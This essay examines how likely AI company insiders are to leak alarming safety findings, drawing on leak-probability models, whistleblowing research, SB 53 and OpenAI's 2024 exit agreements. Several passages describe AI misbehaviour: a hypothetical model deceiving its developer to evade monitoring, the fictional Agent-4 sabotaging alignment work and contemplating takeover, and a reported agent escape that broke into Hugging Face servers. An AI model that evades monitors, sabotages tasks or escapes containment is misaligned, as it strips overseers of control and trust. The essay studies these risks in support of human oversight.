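# How likely AI company insiders are to leak alarming safety findings

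## What counts as a leak, and who would be in a position to leak

Frontier AI companies are the few firms, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, that train the most capable AI models. Their staff test models for dangerous abilities and for misalignment, meaning goals or behaviour the developers did not intend. Outsiders see little of this work directly. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which California's governor requested, noted that most of what outsiders know about a developer's practices is what the developer chose or was required to publish.

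An alarming finding here means an undisclosed internal result suggesting that a model is misaligned, is escaping control or has a catastrophic capability. A company could make such a finding, say nothing and carry on. In some forecasts of advanced AI, an employee then makes the finding public, which gives outsiders a chance to slow development. How plausible this is depends partly on what the employee would have to do, and people use "leaking" and "whistleblowing" for several different acts.

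### Leaks and similar acts

A leak is the disclosure of non-public information to the press or public without the company's permission. Scholars have not settled on a definition. *The Leaky Leviathan* (Pozen 2013), a study of leaks from the US government, defines a leak more narrowly, as a targeted disclosure that a government insider makes to a member of the media, outside any formal process and with an expectation of anonymity. The information must also be confidential by law, policy or convention. The anonymity condition makes sense for Washington but fits AI companies badly, because an engineer who gives test logs to a newspaper under their own name still makes the finding public.

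Whistleblowing partly overlaps with leaking. *Organizational Dissidence* (Near and Miceli, 1985) defines it as current or former members of an organisation disclosing illegal, immoral or illegitimate practices under their employer's control to people or organisations that may be able to act. This definition covers a complaint to the board about a suppressed safety result, even though that isn't a leak. Telling a reporter a product's launch date is a leak, but it isn't whistleblowing because it reveals no wrongdoing.

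| Act | Who receives the information | Does the company permit it? | What the public learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal complaint | Managers, compliance staff or the board | Usually | Nothing |
| Report to a regulator | A public authority | Not necessarily | Nothing, unless the authority publishes |
| Public resignation without documents | Press or public | No | That an insider is worried |
| Authorised disclosure | Whomever the company chooses | Yes | What the company selects |
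| Leak | Press or public | No | Internal information |

Public resignations are easy to mistake for leaks. Tech Brew's *One exit after another* (2026) reports that at least four senior people at OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI left publicly in a single week of February 2026. One of them, the Anthropic safety researcher Mrinank Sharma, posted a two-page letter warning that "the world is in peril." Readers of such a letter learn that someone close to the work is worried, but they don't get a test result they could check. The letter would be a leak if it described an unpublished result, even with no document attached.

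Authorised disclosures can be just as alarming as leaks. In July 2026, OpenAI itself revealed that a swarm of its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for AI models.

Whether a disclosure was permitted is harder to determine than the table suggests. Pozen found that much of what people call government leaking happens in a grey area between full authorisation and none, and AI companies have one too. In October 2026 OpenAI fired three safety researchers, saying that they had violated policies on handling sensitive information. One of them, Tomek Korbak, said the company had objected to how he communicated with METR, a nonprofit evaluator that OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face incident, and that talking to METR was his job. OpenAI gave no more specific reason and denied that the firings were about safety concerns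 or speaking out, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). Korbak's account doesn't describe a leak, since METR is neither the press nor the public. Colleagues could still conclude that they may lose their jobs for sharing information with an approved outsider if the company later disagrees about what it approved.

### Channels and contracts

An insider with a concern can raise it within the company, take it to a regulator or another authority, or take it to the press or straight to the public. Karl Koch, who founded a Berlin nonprofit that supports concerned AI employees, described these internal, external and public channels in *The AI Whistleblower Initiative*, an August 2025 interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution. Only a disclosure through the public channel can be a leak. Koch expects people to use that channel when they are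 making no progress, or when they think a regulator would make things worse or collude with the company.

Most people seem to raise their concerns internally first. Koch recalled figures from the US Securities and Exchange Commission showing that more than 70 percent of those who came to it had already done so. Nathan Labenz, the podcast's host, also raised concerns internally in 2022, when he was an outside tester of OpenAI's GPT-4. He thought the testing effort was too small and the safety measures were ineffective, so he consulted friends in the AI safety field and then went to a member of OpenAI's board. OpenAI dismissed him from the programme and, by his account, said it was because he had talked to someone outside.

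A report through the external channel may never become public either. SB 53 (2025), California's frontier AI law, exempts reports of safety incidents from the state's public records act. Such a report might be enough for a forecast in which government steps in, but one that depends on public outrage requires press coverage.

Two kinds of contract limit what insiders can make public. A non-disclosure agreement forbids sharing confidential information, while a non-disparagement agreement forbids criticizing the company, even when the criticism is true and uses nothing confidential. Saunders, a former OpenAI employee, explains the difference in *My Perspective On "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence"*. His title refers to an open letter he signed, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Hilton, Kokotajlo, Kumar and colleagues, June 2024). An engineer who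 tells a reporter "I no longer trust this company" has broken a non-disparagement agreement but may not have broken a non-disclosure agreement. Handing over test logs breaches the non-disclosure agreement even if the engineer adds no criticism.

Saunders also separates confidential information from trade secrets. Confidential information can be anything non-public, including internal discussions. Trade secrets are facts about how a system works that would help another organisation copy it. An alarming finding is always confidential, but an insider could often describe it without giving a competitor anything useful. For example, saying that a model hid its actions from the monitoring system doesn't reveal how to train the model.

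### From finding to publication

Before an alarming finding can reach the public through a leak, five things have to happen:

1. Someone sees the finding.
2. That person recognises what it means.
3. They decide to take it outside the company.
4. They have evidence to show.
5. They find a recipient who understands the evidence and publishes it in time to matter.

The chance that all five steps happen is lower than the chance of any single step. To illustrate with made-up numbers, if each step had an 80 percent chance of happening once the earlier ones had, all five would happen for a given insider about a third of the time (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33).

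An insider may see a result without understanding it, particularly in AI, where there may be no broken law or falsified record to point to. Roughly half of the insiders who answered a survey by Koch's organisation had low confidence in their own ability to judge risks. The survey was still running when he described it, and it went out partly through the organisation's own network, so it may not represent AI staff in general. Labenz's experience is consistent with it, though. OpenAI would not tell him what safety measures it planned before release. When ChatGPT came out a few weeks after his dismissal, he saw that the company had better controls than he had assumed, and he now says its silence had left him with an impression far worse than the reality. If he had leaked his concerns before then, he would have been sincere but partly wrong. Someone with an equally partial view could also make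 the opposite mistake and assume that colleagues were handling a problem when nobody was.

In Near and Miceli's general model, people who observe wrongdoing are more likely to report it if they think it is serious, know where to report it, believe that reporting will work and see no other way to stop it. Their personal situation also matters, including whether they could find another job. In a 1981 survey of US federal employees that Near and Miceli cite, about 80 percent of respondents named effectiveness as one of the two things that would most motivate them to report, and about 40 percent named protection from retaliation. An AI company employee who is legally protected may therefore still keep quiet if they expect the public not to care.

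Evidence matters both to insiders deciding whether to report and to the audience judging what they say. Miceli and Near (1985), in *Characteristics of Organizational Climate and Perceived Wrongdoing Associated with Whistle-Blowing Decisions*, analysed questionnaires from nearly 8,600 employees of 15 organisations. Those who had observed wrongdoing were more likely to report it if they had convincing evidence and if the wrongdoing was serious. This pattern is believable but doesn't prove cause, since people who reported something may later remember their evidence as stronger than it was. The journalist Casey Newton was sympathetic to the signatories of the 2024 letter, but wrote in Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* that readers hoping for dramatic allegations would probably be disappointed. He allowed that confidentiality agreements might explain why the charges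 felt thin. Documents would make a leak credible, but sharing them is also the clearest breach of a non-disclosure agreement.

Insiders may also have little time to act. Labenz's episode lasted about three months, from the start of testing to the launch of ChatGPT, and he never got as far as deciding whether to go public. GPT-4 was released about six months after its training ended, and Labenz observed in 2025 that such windows were shrinking. An insider who properly tries managers first, then a regulator, then a reporter could still be too late.

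### Who sees such findings

The company's own evaluators and safety researchers are best placed to leak. They design the tests, read the transcripts and know what a normal result looks like. Near and Miceli point out that for some employees, such as internal auditors, reporting wrongdoing is part of the job, although they may face unofficial pressure to stay silent. Safety evaluators are in much the same position. Telling a manager about an alarming result is part of their work, but if the manager shelves it, they face the hard choice of whether to take it further.

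Managers see results from several teams and may understand them better as a whole than any one researcher does. They are also the people who would have decided to keep an alarming finding secret. Engineers outside the safety teams come across misbehaviour by accident when they use unreleased models for everyday tasks. Contractors and suppliers' employees, including the people who label training data, usually see only fragments. Koch thinks they could still spot concerning behaviour without the full context, but Bommasani and colleagues considered it a central open question whether legal protection should cover contractors.

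Outside testers sometimes see a great deal. OpenAI has supported independent evaluations of early model versions since GPT-4, and for GPT-5 these covered scheming, deception and the subversion of oversight. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) assessed part of a risk report by Anthropic. The reviewers had five passages that the public version of the report left out, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. But they saw only what the company agreed to show them, which might not include a result that managers had shelved. Koch also noted that evaluators have a conflict of interest, because a developer can refuse them access the next time.

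Koch told The Cognitive Revolution that "probably" a few thousand people globally are in the core group who might see the gravest problems, such as loss of control over a model. He thought that many more people on the fringes could notice lesser problems. Labenz guessed hundreds to low thousands. Neither man gave a method, so these are informed guesses about the industry as of August 2025. They also cover every company and every possible finding. The number of people who know about one particular result at one company must be far smaller, and need-to-know rules, which give staff only the information their own task requires, can shrink it to a single team.

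### The test case

A hypothetical case makes it easier to compare how different laws would help an insider. A company is developing a large, unreleased model that its staff already use for ordinary work such as writing and running code. While doing this work, the model deceives its developer to get around monitoring, disguising some of its actions so that the monitoring system records nothing unusual. An employee in California notices, saves the logs and writes up what happened. Managers read the write-up and shelve it. Development continues, and nobody outside the company hears about the deception.

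The details of the test case follow the legal definition of a critical safety incident in SB 53, which lists four kinds of event. Three require that harm has already occurred. The fourth can happen before anyone is harmed. It occurs when a frontier model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, outside an evaluation designed to elicit that behaviour, and in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk. The model in the test case was trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, the law's size threshold. The employee and the managers could honestly disagree about whether its behaviour demonstrates a materially increased risk.

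This case is a favourable test of whether leaks happen, because the employee has seen the behaviour, believes it is serious and holds the evidence. The employee still has to decide to act and find someone who will understand the logs and publish in time.

In a second version, the model, the employee and the managers are the same, but the deception appears only in an evaluation that the safety team built to provoke it, so it falls outside the definition of a critical safety incident. This matters because provoking bad behaviour under controlled conditions is a large part of what safety evaluators do, and many alarming findings would probably first appear this way. Managers can also argue that the test was contrived and that the model has never behaved like this in real use. The employee may partly agree, and has to decide whether that is a good reason to wait.

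## Models and scenarios: how the chance of a leak depends on numbers and time

The employee in the test case might be one of five people who know about the logs, or one of five hundred. Each extra person is a potential leaker, and each extra month gives all of them more time to act. Any forecast that includes a leak therefore depends on guesses about how many people know, how long the secret must be kept and how willing each person is to leak it.

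### A leak in a forecast

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, April 2025) describes month by month how a fictional company called OpenBrain builds AI that surpasses humans at every task. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, co-signed the 2024 "right to warn" letter. He and his co-authors present the scenario as one concrete future among many possible ones.

In the AI 2027 scenario, leaking from the fictional company OpenBrain is hard. From January 2027, only the immediate team, company leaders, security staff, a few dozen US officials and some Chinese spies know what its best model can do. In May, a Defense Department contract brings in security clearances, and OpenBrain sidelines or fires employees who sympathise with AI safety because it fears they might blow the whistle. In August, the White House adds wiretaps on employees.

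The alarming finding in September concerns Agent-4, a model better at AI research than any human. Monitoring by Agent-3, an older model, shows that Agent-4 does better on some alignment tasks when noise disrupts its processing, almost as if it had been using its intelligence to sabotage those tasks. Probes of Agent-4's internal activity also suggest that it thinks about deception and AI takeover surprisingly often. The human alignment researchers describe this evidence in an internal memo, and the safety team asks the company to stop using Agent-4 until the team can test it further. Company leaders hesitate because the evidence is circumstantial and a Chinese competitor is only two months behind.

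In October a whistleblower leaks the memo to the *New York Times*. The newspaper also reports that the model has extreme bioweapons capabilities and could automate most white-collar jobs. Congress issues subpoenas, foreign leaders demand a pause, and the US government sets up an Oversight Committee to run OpenBrain jointly with its executives. The concerned researchers put their case to this committee. The story then splits into a "slowdown" ending and a "race" ending. In the slowdown ending, the committee votes 6–4 to slow down and reassess.

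The leak happens before the story splits into its two endings, so in this forecast a leak doesn't guarantee a slowdown. The slowdown vote would have gone the other way if two committee members had changed their minds, and the White House is already nervous before a major newspaper publishes anything. The main text describes the act of leaking in one sentence and gives no motive or method. But the circumstances help the leaker, because researchers have already put the evidence in writing and the newspaper prints it about a month later.

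The AI Futures Project has since proposed a way to rely less on leaks. Its second scenario, *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, is a recommendation rather than a prediction. In it, the US and Chinese governments act to delay superintelligence until 2040. According to Axios's *First look* (2026), Kokotajlo said that AI companies should be transparent about "everything but the model weights" (the numbers that make up a trained model) so that outside groups can check their work. Axios's summary of the plan doesn't mention whistleblowers. Under a rule like Kokotajlo's, OpenBrain itself would have had to disclose the memo, and the public would have learned about Agent-4 without anyone risking their career.

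### The simplest model

Suppose that everyone who knows about a finding has the same chance, r, of leaking it in any one year, and that each person acts independently. The chance that one person stays silent for a year is 1 − r, and the chance that they stay silent for t years is (1 − r)^t. The secret survives only if all N people stay silent, which has a probability of (1 − r)^(N×t). The chance of at least one leak is therefore:

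P = 1 − (1 − r)^(N×t)

The number of people and the length of time affect the chance of a leak only through their product, measured in person-years. Twenty people who keep a secret for six months run the same risk as ten people who keep it for a year.

This example assumes a yearly leak rate, r, of 1 percent per person, chosen only for illustration, and a secret that has to last half a year. The chance of a leak is about 10 percent if 20 people know, about 63 percent if 200 know, and nearly 100 percent if 2,000 know. A leak becomes more likely than not after roughly 0.69/r person-years. At 1 percent, that is 69 person-years, such as 138 people for six months or 23 people for three years.

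The leak in *AI 2027* requires a higher rate because it comes only about a month after the memo. If 200 people knew, a yearly rate of 1 percent would give a 15 percent chance of a leak in that month. For an even chance, the yearly rate would have to be about 4 percent with 200 people or about 34 percent with 20. These rates would be very high for ordinary company secrets, but they are more plausible for researchers who think their employer's AI may be planning a takeover.

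### A yearly rate from past scandals

Finding a realistic value for r is the hard part. *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs* (Grimes, 2016) estimates one from three secrets that insiders exposed. Grimes wanted to know whether large hoaxes, such as a faked moon landing, could stay hidden. For each secret, he took the number of people involved and the time until exposure, assumed that the chance of exposure had reached at least 50 percent by then, and solved for the lowest rate that would fit.

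| Case | People counted | Years until exposure | Yearly rate per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM internet surveillance | 30,000 | 6 | 4.09 in a million |
| Tuskegee syphilis experiment | 6,700 | 25 | 4.20 in a million |
| FBI forensics scandal | 500 | 6 | 245 in a million |

Edward Snowden, a contractor, exposed the US National Security Agency's PRISM programme in 2013. Peter Buxtun exposed the Tuskegee experiment, in which the US Public Health Service withheld penicillin from Black men with syphilis. Frederic Whitehurst revealed that the FBI's laboratory was using unsound forensic methods, after writing several hundred letters about them to his superiors.

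Grimes used the lowest of the three rates, about four in a million, to assess the hoaxes. At that rate, a leak from an AI company looks very unlikely. The next table uses the simple formula to give the chance of at least one leak within half a year.

| People who know | At 4.09 in a million | At 245 in a million | At 1 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.004% | 0.2% | 10% |
| 200 | 0.04% | 2.4% | 63% |
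| 2,000 | 0.4% | 22% | Over 99.9% |

If 2,000 people know about a finding, a leak could be nearly certain or very unlikely, depending on r. The number of insiders matters too, but a company is far more likely to know its headcount to within a factor of ten than anyone is to know r that precisely.

Four in a million is almost certainly too low for an AI company. Grimes was arguing that even very discreet conspirators would eventually fail, so he made assumptions in their favour. The 30,000 people in the PRISM case are the agency's entire staff, and he acknowledged that far fewer probably knew about the programme. For Tuskegee he used the present-day officer corps of the whole Public Health Service. For the FBI he counted all 500 forensic staff, although only 28 agents did the hair analysis that became the best-known part of the scandal. Using 28 instead of 500 raises his yearly rate for the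 FBI case more than tenfold, to about 0.4 percent, not far from the illustrative 1 percent. The true number was probably higher than 28, since Whitehurst's complaints went well beyond hair analysis.

One of Hagen's main objections in *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?* (2022) was that an institution's size is a poor guide to how many people inside it know a secret. He also reported the philosopher Dentith's objection that none of the three people who exposed these secrets was a conspirator. Hagen thought this went too far, because all three worked inside the system they exposed. Dentith's point is still useful for AI companies, where N should include people who come across a finding in their work, like the employee in the test case, as well as the managers who decided to shelve it.

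Another of Hagen's objections, however, suggests that leaks may look more common than they are, because researchers can study only the secrets that came out and can't count those still hidden. Grimes accepted that this bias was possible but thought his other assumptions more than made up for it. He may be right, but three very different cases aren't enough to settle the question.

His model also equates a leak with exposure, but some leaks fail to expose the secret. Hagen points out that Mark Klein, an AT&T technician, alleged in 2006 that his company was giving the National Security Agency access to vast amounts of data. Two of the agency's employees, Thomas Drake and Bill Binney, also revealed relevant information. These disclosures got some coverage but changed little, and Hagen thinks Snowden succeeded because he had proof. In the Tuskegee case, a group that included a Public Health Service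 employee sent an editorial about the experiment to two national newspapers, and nothing happened. The fitted rates therefore measure how often someone successfully exposes a secret, and the rate at which people try must be higher.

Grimes first calculates φ = 1 − (1 − p)^N, where p is his symbol for r, and then the chance of exposure, L = 1 − e^(−φt). Since φ can't exceed 1, his equation never gives more than a 39 percent chance of exposure within half a year, however many people know. It gives almost the same answers as the simple formula when p is four in a million. But when p is 1 percent and 200 people know, it gives 35 percent for half a year, while the simple formula gives 63 percent. Within a week of publication, readers writing in PLOS ONE's *Reader Comments* (2016) raised a separate mathematical problem. Grimes (2016), in *Correction*, then replaced the equation for cases in which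 the number of conspirators changes over time. His results for a constant number still stand.

### Where the assumptions fail

Insiders at the same company don't decide independently whether to leak, because they have signed similar contracts, talk to the same colleagues and hear the same reassurances from managers. Suppose there is a 50 percent chance that everyone accepts the reassurances and nobody leaks, and a 50 percent chance that nobody accepts them and each person leaks at a rate of 2 percent a year. The average rate is still 1 percent a year. But for 200 people over half a year, the chance of a leak is 43 percent, compared with 63 percent if they acted independently. With 2,000 people, it levels off at 50 percent instead of approaching certainty. A large headcount therefore raises the chance of a leak by less than the simple formula implies, because one persuasive argument from management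 can keep hundreds of people quiet.

Employees can also encourage each other to speak. Someone who would never leak alone may do so with two trusted colleagues. After a first leak, others may follow. These later leaks don't change the chance of a first one, but they make the story harder for the company to deny.

The rate also changes over time. In a later paper, *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories*, Grimes describes his leak process as "memoryless", meaning that the chance of a leak next month doesn't depend on what has happened so far. Whitehurst's hundreds of letters suggest that it does. If 200 employees spend the first three months of a six-month secret trying to persuade their managers, only 50 person-years remain in which they might leak. At a leak rate of 1 percent a year per person, the chance of a leak is then about 40 percent instead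 of 63 percent. But employees may be much more willing to leak just after their managers have dismissed their concerns.

How serious the finding is should matter at least as much. Miceli and Near's questionnaire results suggested this, and Grimes expected the rate to vary widely between secrets. An engineer who would never reveal a launch date might well reveal that a model had tried to escape. Surveys of people who have seen wrongdoing at work are a more direct source for r than old scandals, although many of the reports they count are made only inside the organisation.

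Even if r rises with the danger, N may fall as AI systems take over the research. In *AI 2027*, most of OpenBrain's human staff can no longer contribute usefully by June 2027, and by September they can barely follow what the AIs are doing. Automation also makes potential leakers easier to remove. OpenBrain loses little by firing the safety sympathisers because AI already does so much of the work. At a 1 percent rate, cutting the number of people who know from 200 to 20 lowers the chance of a leak within half a year from 63 percent to 10 percent. The first to notice and report the warning signs in the story is also an AI, Agent-3. If it had not reported them, there might have been no memo to leak.

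The time a secret must last also shrinks. By September, OpenBrain is making a year's worth of ordinary algorithmic progress every week. A secret kept for one month may then cover more development than one kept for several years would today. Hagen, drawing on the philosopher David Coady, notes that many conspiracies succeed with only temporary secrecy because exposure comes too late to matter. The same would be true for a company that needed only a few weeks to train its next model.

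### An insider's choice

The value of r depends on how individual people weigh what a leak would achieve against what they would lose by it. *Suspicious conspiracy theories* discusses Charles Pigden's idea of "defectibility", which applies when a conspiracy's members can reveal it with little loss to themselves and for a high reward. For an employee with an alarming finding, the reward might be money, a safer world or a clear conscience.

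This can be written as a simple inequality. A purely calculating insider would leak if

q × B + M > d × C + H

Here q is the chance that the leak changes what happens, and B is how much the insider values that change. M is how much the insider values having done the right thing, even if nothing changes. On the other side, d is the chance that the company identifies the leaker, and C is what the leaker would then lose, such as a job, shares or a lawsuit. H is any harm the leak does regardless, for example by helping a competitor.

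Suppose an insider sees a 10 percent chance of changing anything and an 80 percent chance of getting caught. Leaving M and H aside, the change would have to be worth eight times the personal loss to justify a leak. If handing over documents raised the chance of success to 30 percent and the chance of getting caught to 95 percent, the change would have to be worth about three times the loss. Evidence can therefore make a leak more attractive even though it makes the leaker easier to catch. This fits the 1981 federal survey, in which effectiveness ranked above protection from retaliation.

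Colleagues can look at the same finding and disagree about whether B is positive. OpenBrain's executives argue that a pause would hand the lead to China. An employee who accepts that argument might think a leak would make the world more dangerous, and would then stay silent even with perfect legal protection and guaranteed anonymity.

The account is easier to apply before a disclosure than to test after one. *Suspicious conspiracy theories* gives Snowden as an example of someone who had a lot to lose by disclosing but even more to gain. But the main evidence that he had more to gain is that he went ahead, which makes the explanation partly circular. Other people at the agency may have had about as much to lose and to gain, and kept quiet.

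Insiders share the benefits of a leak, but the leaker bears most of the harm, so each would prefer someone else to do it. Game theorists call this a volunteer's dilemma, and it can make a leak less likely as more people know. Suppose each person gains b if anyone leaks, a leaker loses c, and each of N people leaks with probability x. One person's leak makes a difference only if the other N − 1 stay silent, so that person is undecided when b × (1 − x)^(N−1) = c. The chance that nobody leaks is then (c/b)^(N/(N−1)). If c is half of b, the chance of a leak is 75 percent when two people know and about 52 percent when 20 know, and it approaches 50 percent as the group grows.

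In this model, extra witnesses make a leak slightly less likely because each can more easily leave it to someone else. Real companies probably fall somewhere between this result and the simple formula. Some employees would feel obliged to act whatever their colleagues did, and a larger group is more likely to include one of them. Secrecy also makes it hard to rely on others, since an employee who doesn't know who else has seen the finding can't be confident that anyone else will act.

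### Whistleblowers as a check on AI agreements

Governments that agreed to limit AI development would face the same uncertainty about insiders in another country. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) examines how states could check each other's compliance, drawing on existing research and 18 expert interviews. It focuses on projects that use thousands of AI chips for several months. It proposes six layers of verification, of which three use technology in or around the chips and three depend on people: whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and the work of national intelligence agencies.

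Baker and colleagues rate whistleblower programmes as relatively simple and ready to use, with precedents elsewhere. The chip-based layers still need substantial research, and some would require new hardware. Whistleblowers could also help with every part of verification. An employee might know that a data centre is missing from the official declarations, or that the company tested a different model from the one it declared. The programmes they describe would be narrow and non-public, so a report would go to a verifier and wouldn't be a leak.

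Their main reservation is that nobody knows how well such programmes would work. They write that this depends on the number and loyalty of the accomplices, which correspond closely to N and r in the simple formula. A large project that runs for months should give many people time to report a violation. But a government determined to cheat could use a small team chosen for loyalty and threaten its members with far worse than dismissal.

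Interviews could help with loyal but uncomfortable employees, because a direct question may draw out something they would never volunteer. How well interviews work depends on whether people can lie without getting caught, which Baker and colleagues also consider uncertain. Interviews and voluntary reports both need a human who knows about the violation, so neither would help much if AI systems did most of the prohibited work. Sensors and network taps at the data centre could still reveal that work, if engineers can make them reliable and secure.

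## The OpenAI exit agreements of 2024 and what contracts can forbid

Employers can use contracts to make speaking out riskier for their staff. In the spring of 2024, after a dismissal gave the first public sign of trouble, former OpenAI employees revealed the extent to which the company had done this.

### A dismissal with two explanations

In April 2024 OpenAI fired two researchers, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, for allegedly leaking information. Woo and Palazzolo, who reported the firings in The Information, could not say what either man had leaked. Aschenbrenner was on the superalignment team, which studied how to control AI systems much smarter than people.

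In June, he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that the supposed leak was a brainstorming document about the safety and security measures OpenAI would need on the way to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do anything a human brain can. He said he had removed a reference to a future computing cluster and then sent the document to three outside researchers for feedback, and that staff shared safety ideas this way all the time. By his account, when he asked which part was confidential, the company pointed to a line about planning for AGI by 2027 or 2028.

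Aschenbrenner also described an older dispute over a memo he wrote in 2023, which argued that OpenAI's defences against foreign spies were badly inadequate. He showed it to colleagues and a few leaders, and after a serious security incident he sent it to a couple of board members. The human resources department then gave him a formal warning. He said that when OpenAI fired him over the document a few months later, it told him that he was being fired rather than warned again because of this earlier warning.

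OpenAI spokesperson Liz Bourgeois said the company appreciated the concerns he had raised, but that "this did not lead to his separation," according to The Star's *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too* (2024), a reprint of a New York Times article.

Outsiders can't tell which account is right, but in both, the document went to three researchers and the memo went to the board, and neither was leaked to the press or public. If colleagues believed Aschenbrenner, they had reason to think that going to the board was dangerous. If they believed the company, they had reason to be careful about showing drafts to outsiders, even when others were doing the same.

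### The exit papers

Aschenbrenner was one of several safety staff to leave. William Saunders left in February and Daniel Kokotajlo in April. In May, the two leaders of the superalignment team, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned within hours of each other. Fortune (2024) took these departures as a sign that OpenAI's safety work might be hollowing out. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a back seat to shiny products," and the team soon ceased to exist. In *Exodus at OpenAI*, Goldman (2024) reported Kokotajlo's estimate that, by August, the staff working on the long-term risks of AGI had fallen from about 30 to about 16.

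Most of these people said very little about why they had left. *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can’t* (Piper, 2024), published in Vox on 17 May, offered an explanation. Piper had seen the agreement that OpenAI gave to departing employees, which combined non-disclosure and non-disparagement terms. It barred them from ever criticising the company, and even admitting that the agreement existed was a breach. Anyone who refused to sign or broke the terms could lose all their vested equity.

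Vested equity is the share of a company that an employee has earned by working there long enough. At a start-up it can be worth far more than salary, and people normally treat it as theirs. A California employment lawyer told Vox that threatening to take it back was "egregious and unusual."

Vox published a second report on 22 May, based on hundreds of pages of leaked documents. A termination letter gave departing employees 60 days to sign a release or lose their vested units. In two cases, the papers expired after seven days. When people asked for more time to find a lawyer, OpenAI's representatives pushed back and reminded them about their equity, and most signed.

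After one former employee refused to sign and hired a lawyer, OpenAI changed its approach. It told him that if he didn't sign, he could not take part in future tender offers, the occasional events at which a private company lets staff sell their shares. He would still own his equity but might have no way to sell it. OpenAI could then truthfully say it had never taken back anyone's equity, while still making the equity's value depend on a signature.

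Kokotajlo also refused to sign. He valued his vested equity at about $1.7 million, roughly 85 percent of his family's net worth. Piper wrote that he had to surrender it. The New York Times, in an article reprinted by the NZ Herald, wrote that he was prepared to forfeit it. The second wording is safer because OpenAI later said it had never cancelled anyone's vested equity, but Kokotajlo expected to lose his when he refused to sign.

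For that price, Kokotajlo kept his right to criticise the company, but he still could not reveal its secrets, because the confidentiality agreement he had signed on joining still bound him. He also had no particular revelation in mind and said at the time that he wasn't sure what he would want to say. Aschenbrenner turned down close to $1 million in similar circumstances. OpenAI had fired him shortly before his first equity was due to vest, but offered him the equity if he would sign.

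Two men accepted a very large personal loss just to keep the option of speaking, so some AI researchers evidently care about more than money. But most of their colleagues who faced the same choice signed the exit agreement, and both men could expect to earn a good living elsewhere.

### OpenAI's retreat and Anthropic's admission

Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied the day after Piper's first report. He wrote that the company had never clawed back vested equity and would not do so, that the provision should never have existed, and that he had not known about it. Vox then obtained company documents that cast doubt on his claim not to have known. Altman had signed incorporation papers in April 2023 that let the company reduce a dismissed employee's vested equity to zero at its "sole and absolute discretion." Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, had signed the termination letter with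 the 60-day deadline. In an internal message also leaked to Vox, Kwon wrote that the provision dated from 2019 and that his team had noticed it about a month earlier.

Altman, Kwon and the chief operating officer, Brad Lightcap, took questions from staff at a meeting on 22 May, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Leaders Address Staff Concerns Over Equity, Johansson* (2024). The next day OpenAI told former employees in writing that it would not cancel their equity, whether or not they had signed. It also removed the non-disparagement clause from its standard exit papers and released most former staff from it. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) noted an exception for mutual clauses, in which the company had also promised not to criticise the employee. Vox pointed out that OpenAI had not promised to let critics sell their shares on the same terms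 as everyone else. A spokesperson said only that former employees had historically been able to sell at the same price wherever they worked, and that the company didn't expect this to change.

OpenAI backed down over six days. Piper's description of the agreement led to an apology and a promise about equity, and the company offered the broader release after Vox obtained signed documents. This sequence supports the idea that evidence makes a disclosure more effective, although pressure from OpenAI's employees was also growing and probably contributed.

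Anthropic also used such terms. In mid-2024 one of its co-founders acknowledged that the company had routinely put non-disparagement clauses in severance agreements and in some employment contracts outside the United States. He said that this conflicted with Anthropic's mission and that the company had begun removing the clauses on 1 June. He added that former staff could say they had signed one, and that Anthropic would not enforce it against anyone raising safety concerns. Anthropic had never made vested equity depend on silence, he said, so its former employees had less to lose than OpenAI's. He also conceded that some agreements had been unclear about whether people could mention them. One former employee replied that his agreement had clearly been secret, and Anthropic released him from it entirely.

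### The Right to Warn letter

On 4 June 2024, twelve days after OpenAI released former staff from their non-disparagement obligations, 13 current and former employees of AI companies published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Eleven were from OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind. The AI scientists Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell endorsed it.

Six of the 13 signatories were anonymous. All four who still worked at OpenAI withheld their names, while the only other current employee, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, gave his. Six of the eight former employees also gave their names. These numbers are tiny, but they fit what Kokotajlo told the New York Times about OpenAI's current staff fearing retaliation. Cancelling the exit terms had not removed that fear, because a company can fire or sideline current employees without using an exit agreement.

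The signatories asked AI companies to commit to four principles:

1. Companies would not make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism over risks, and would not punish such criticism by withholding vested economic benefits.
2. They would set up a verifiably anonymous way for current and former employees to raise concerns with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation.
3. They would support open criticism and let people raise concerns with those bodies or the public, as long as trade secrets stayed protected.
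4. They would not retaliate against people who publicly share confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

Only the last principle would clearly protect someone who published an alarming finding along with confidential evidence. The signatories said employees should remain free to go to the public until their company has an adequate anonymous process. After that, employees should use the process first and avoid releasing confidential information unnecessarily, so they would have to see the process fail before going public.

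The signatories argued that ordinary whistleblower protections focus on illegal activity, whereas many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated. A bank employee who reports fraud can point to a law the bank has broken. In June 2024 the employee in the test case would have struggled to do so, because no California or federal law specifically required an AI company to report that a model had deceived its monitors. California's SB 53 later filled part of this gap. Lawrence Lessig, the legal scholar who represented the group without charge, called employees "an important line of safety defence" that would disappear if they could not speak freely.

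OpenAI's spokesperson Lindsey Held replied that the company was proud of its safety record, agreed that rigorous debate was crucial and already had ways for employees to raise concerns, including an anonymous integrity hotline. The hotline partly met the signatories' request for an anonymous process, but Held's reply did not address their request to tolerate public disclosures when such a process fails. The signatories had already argued that reporting concerns only to the company was of little use if the company was the problem.

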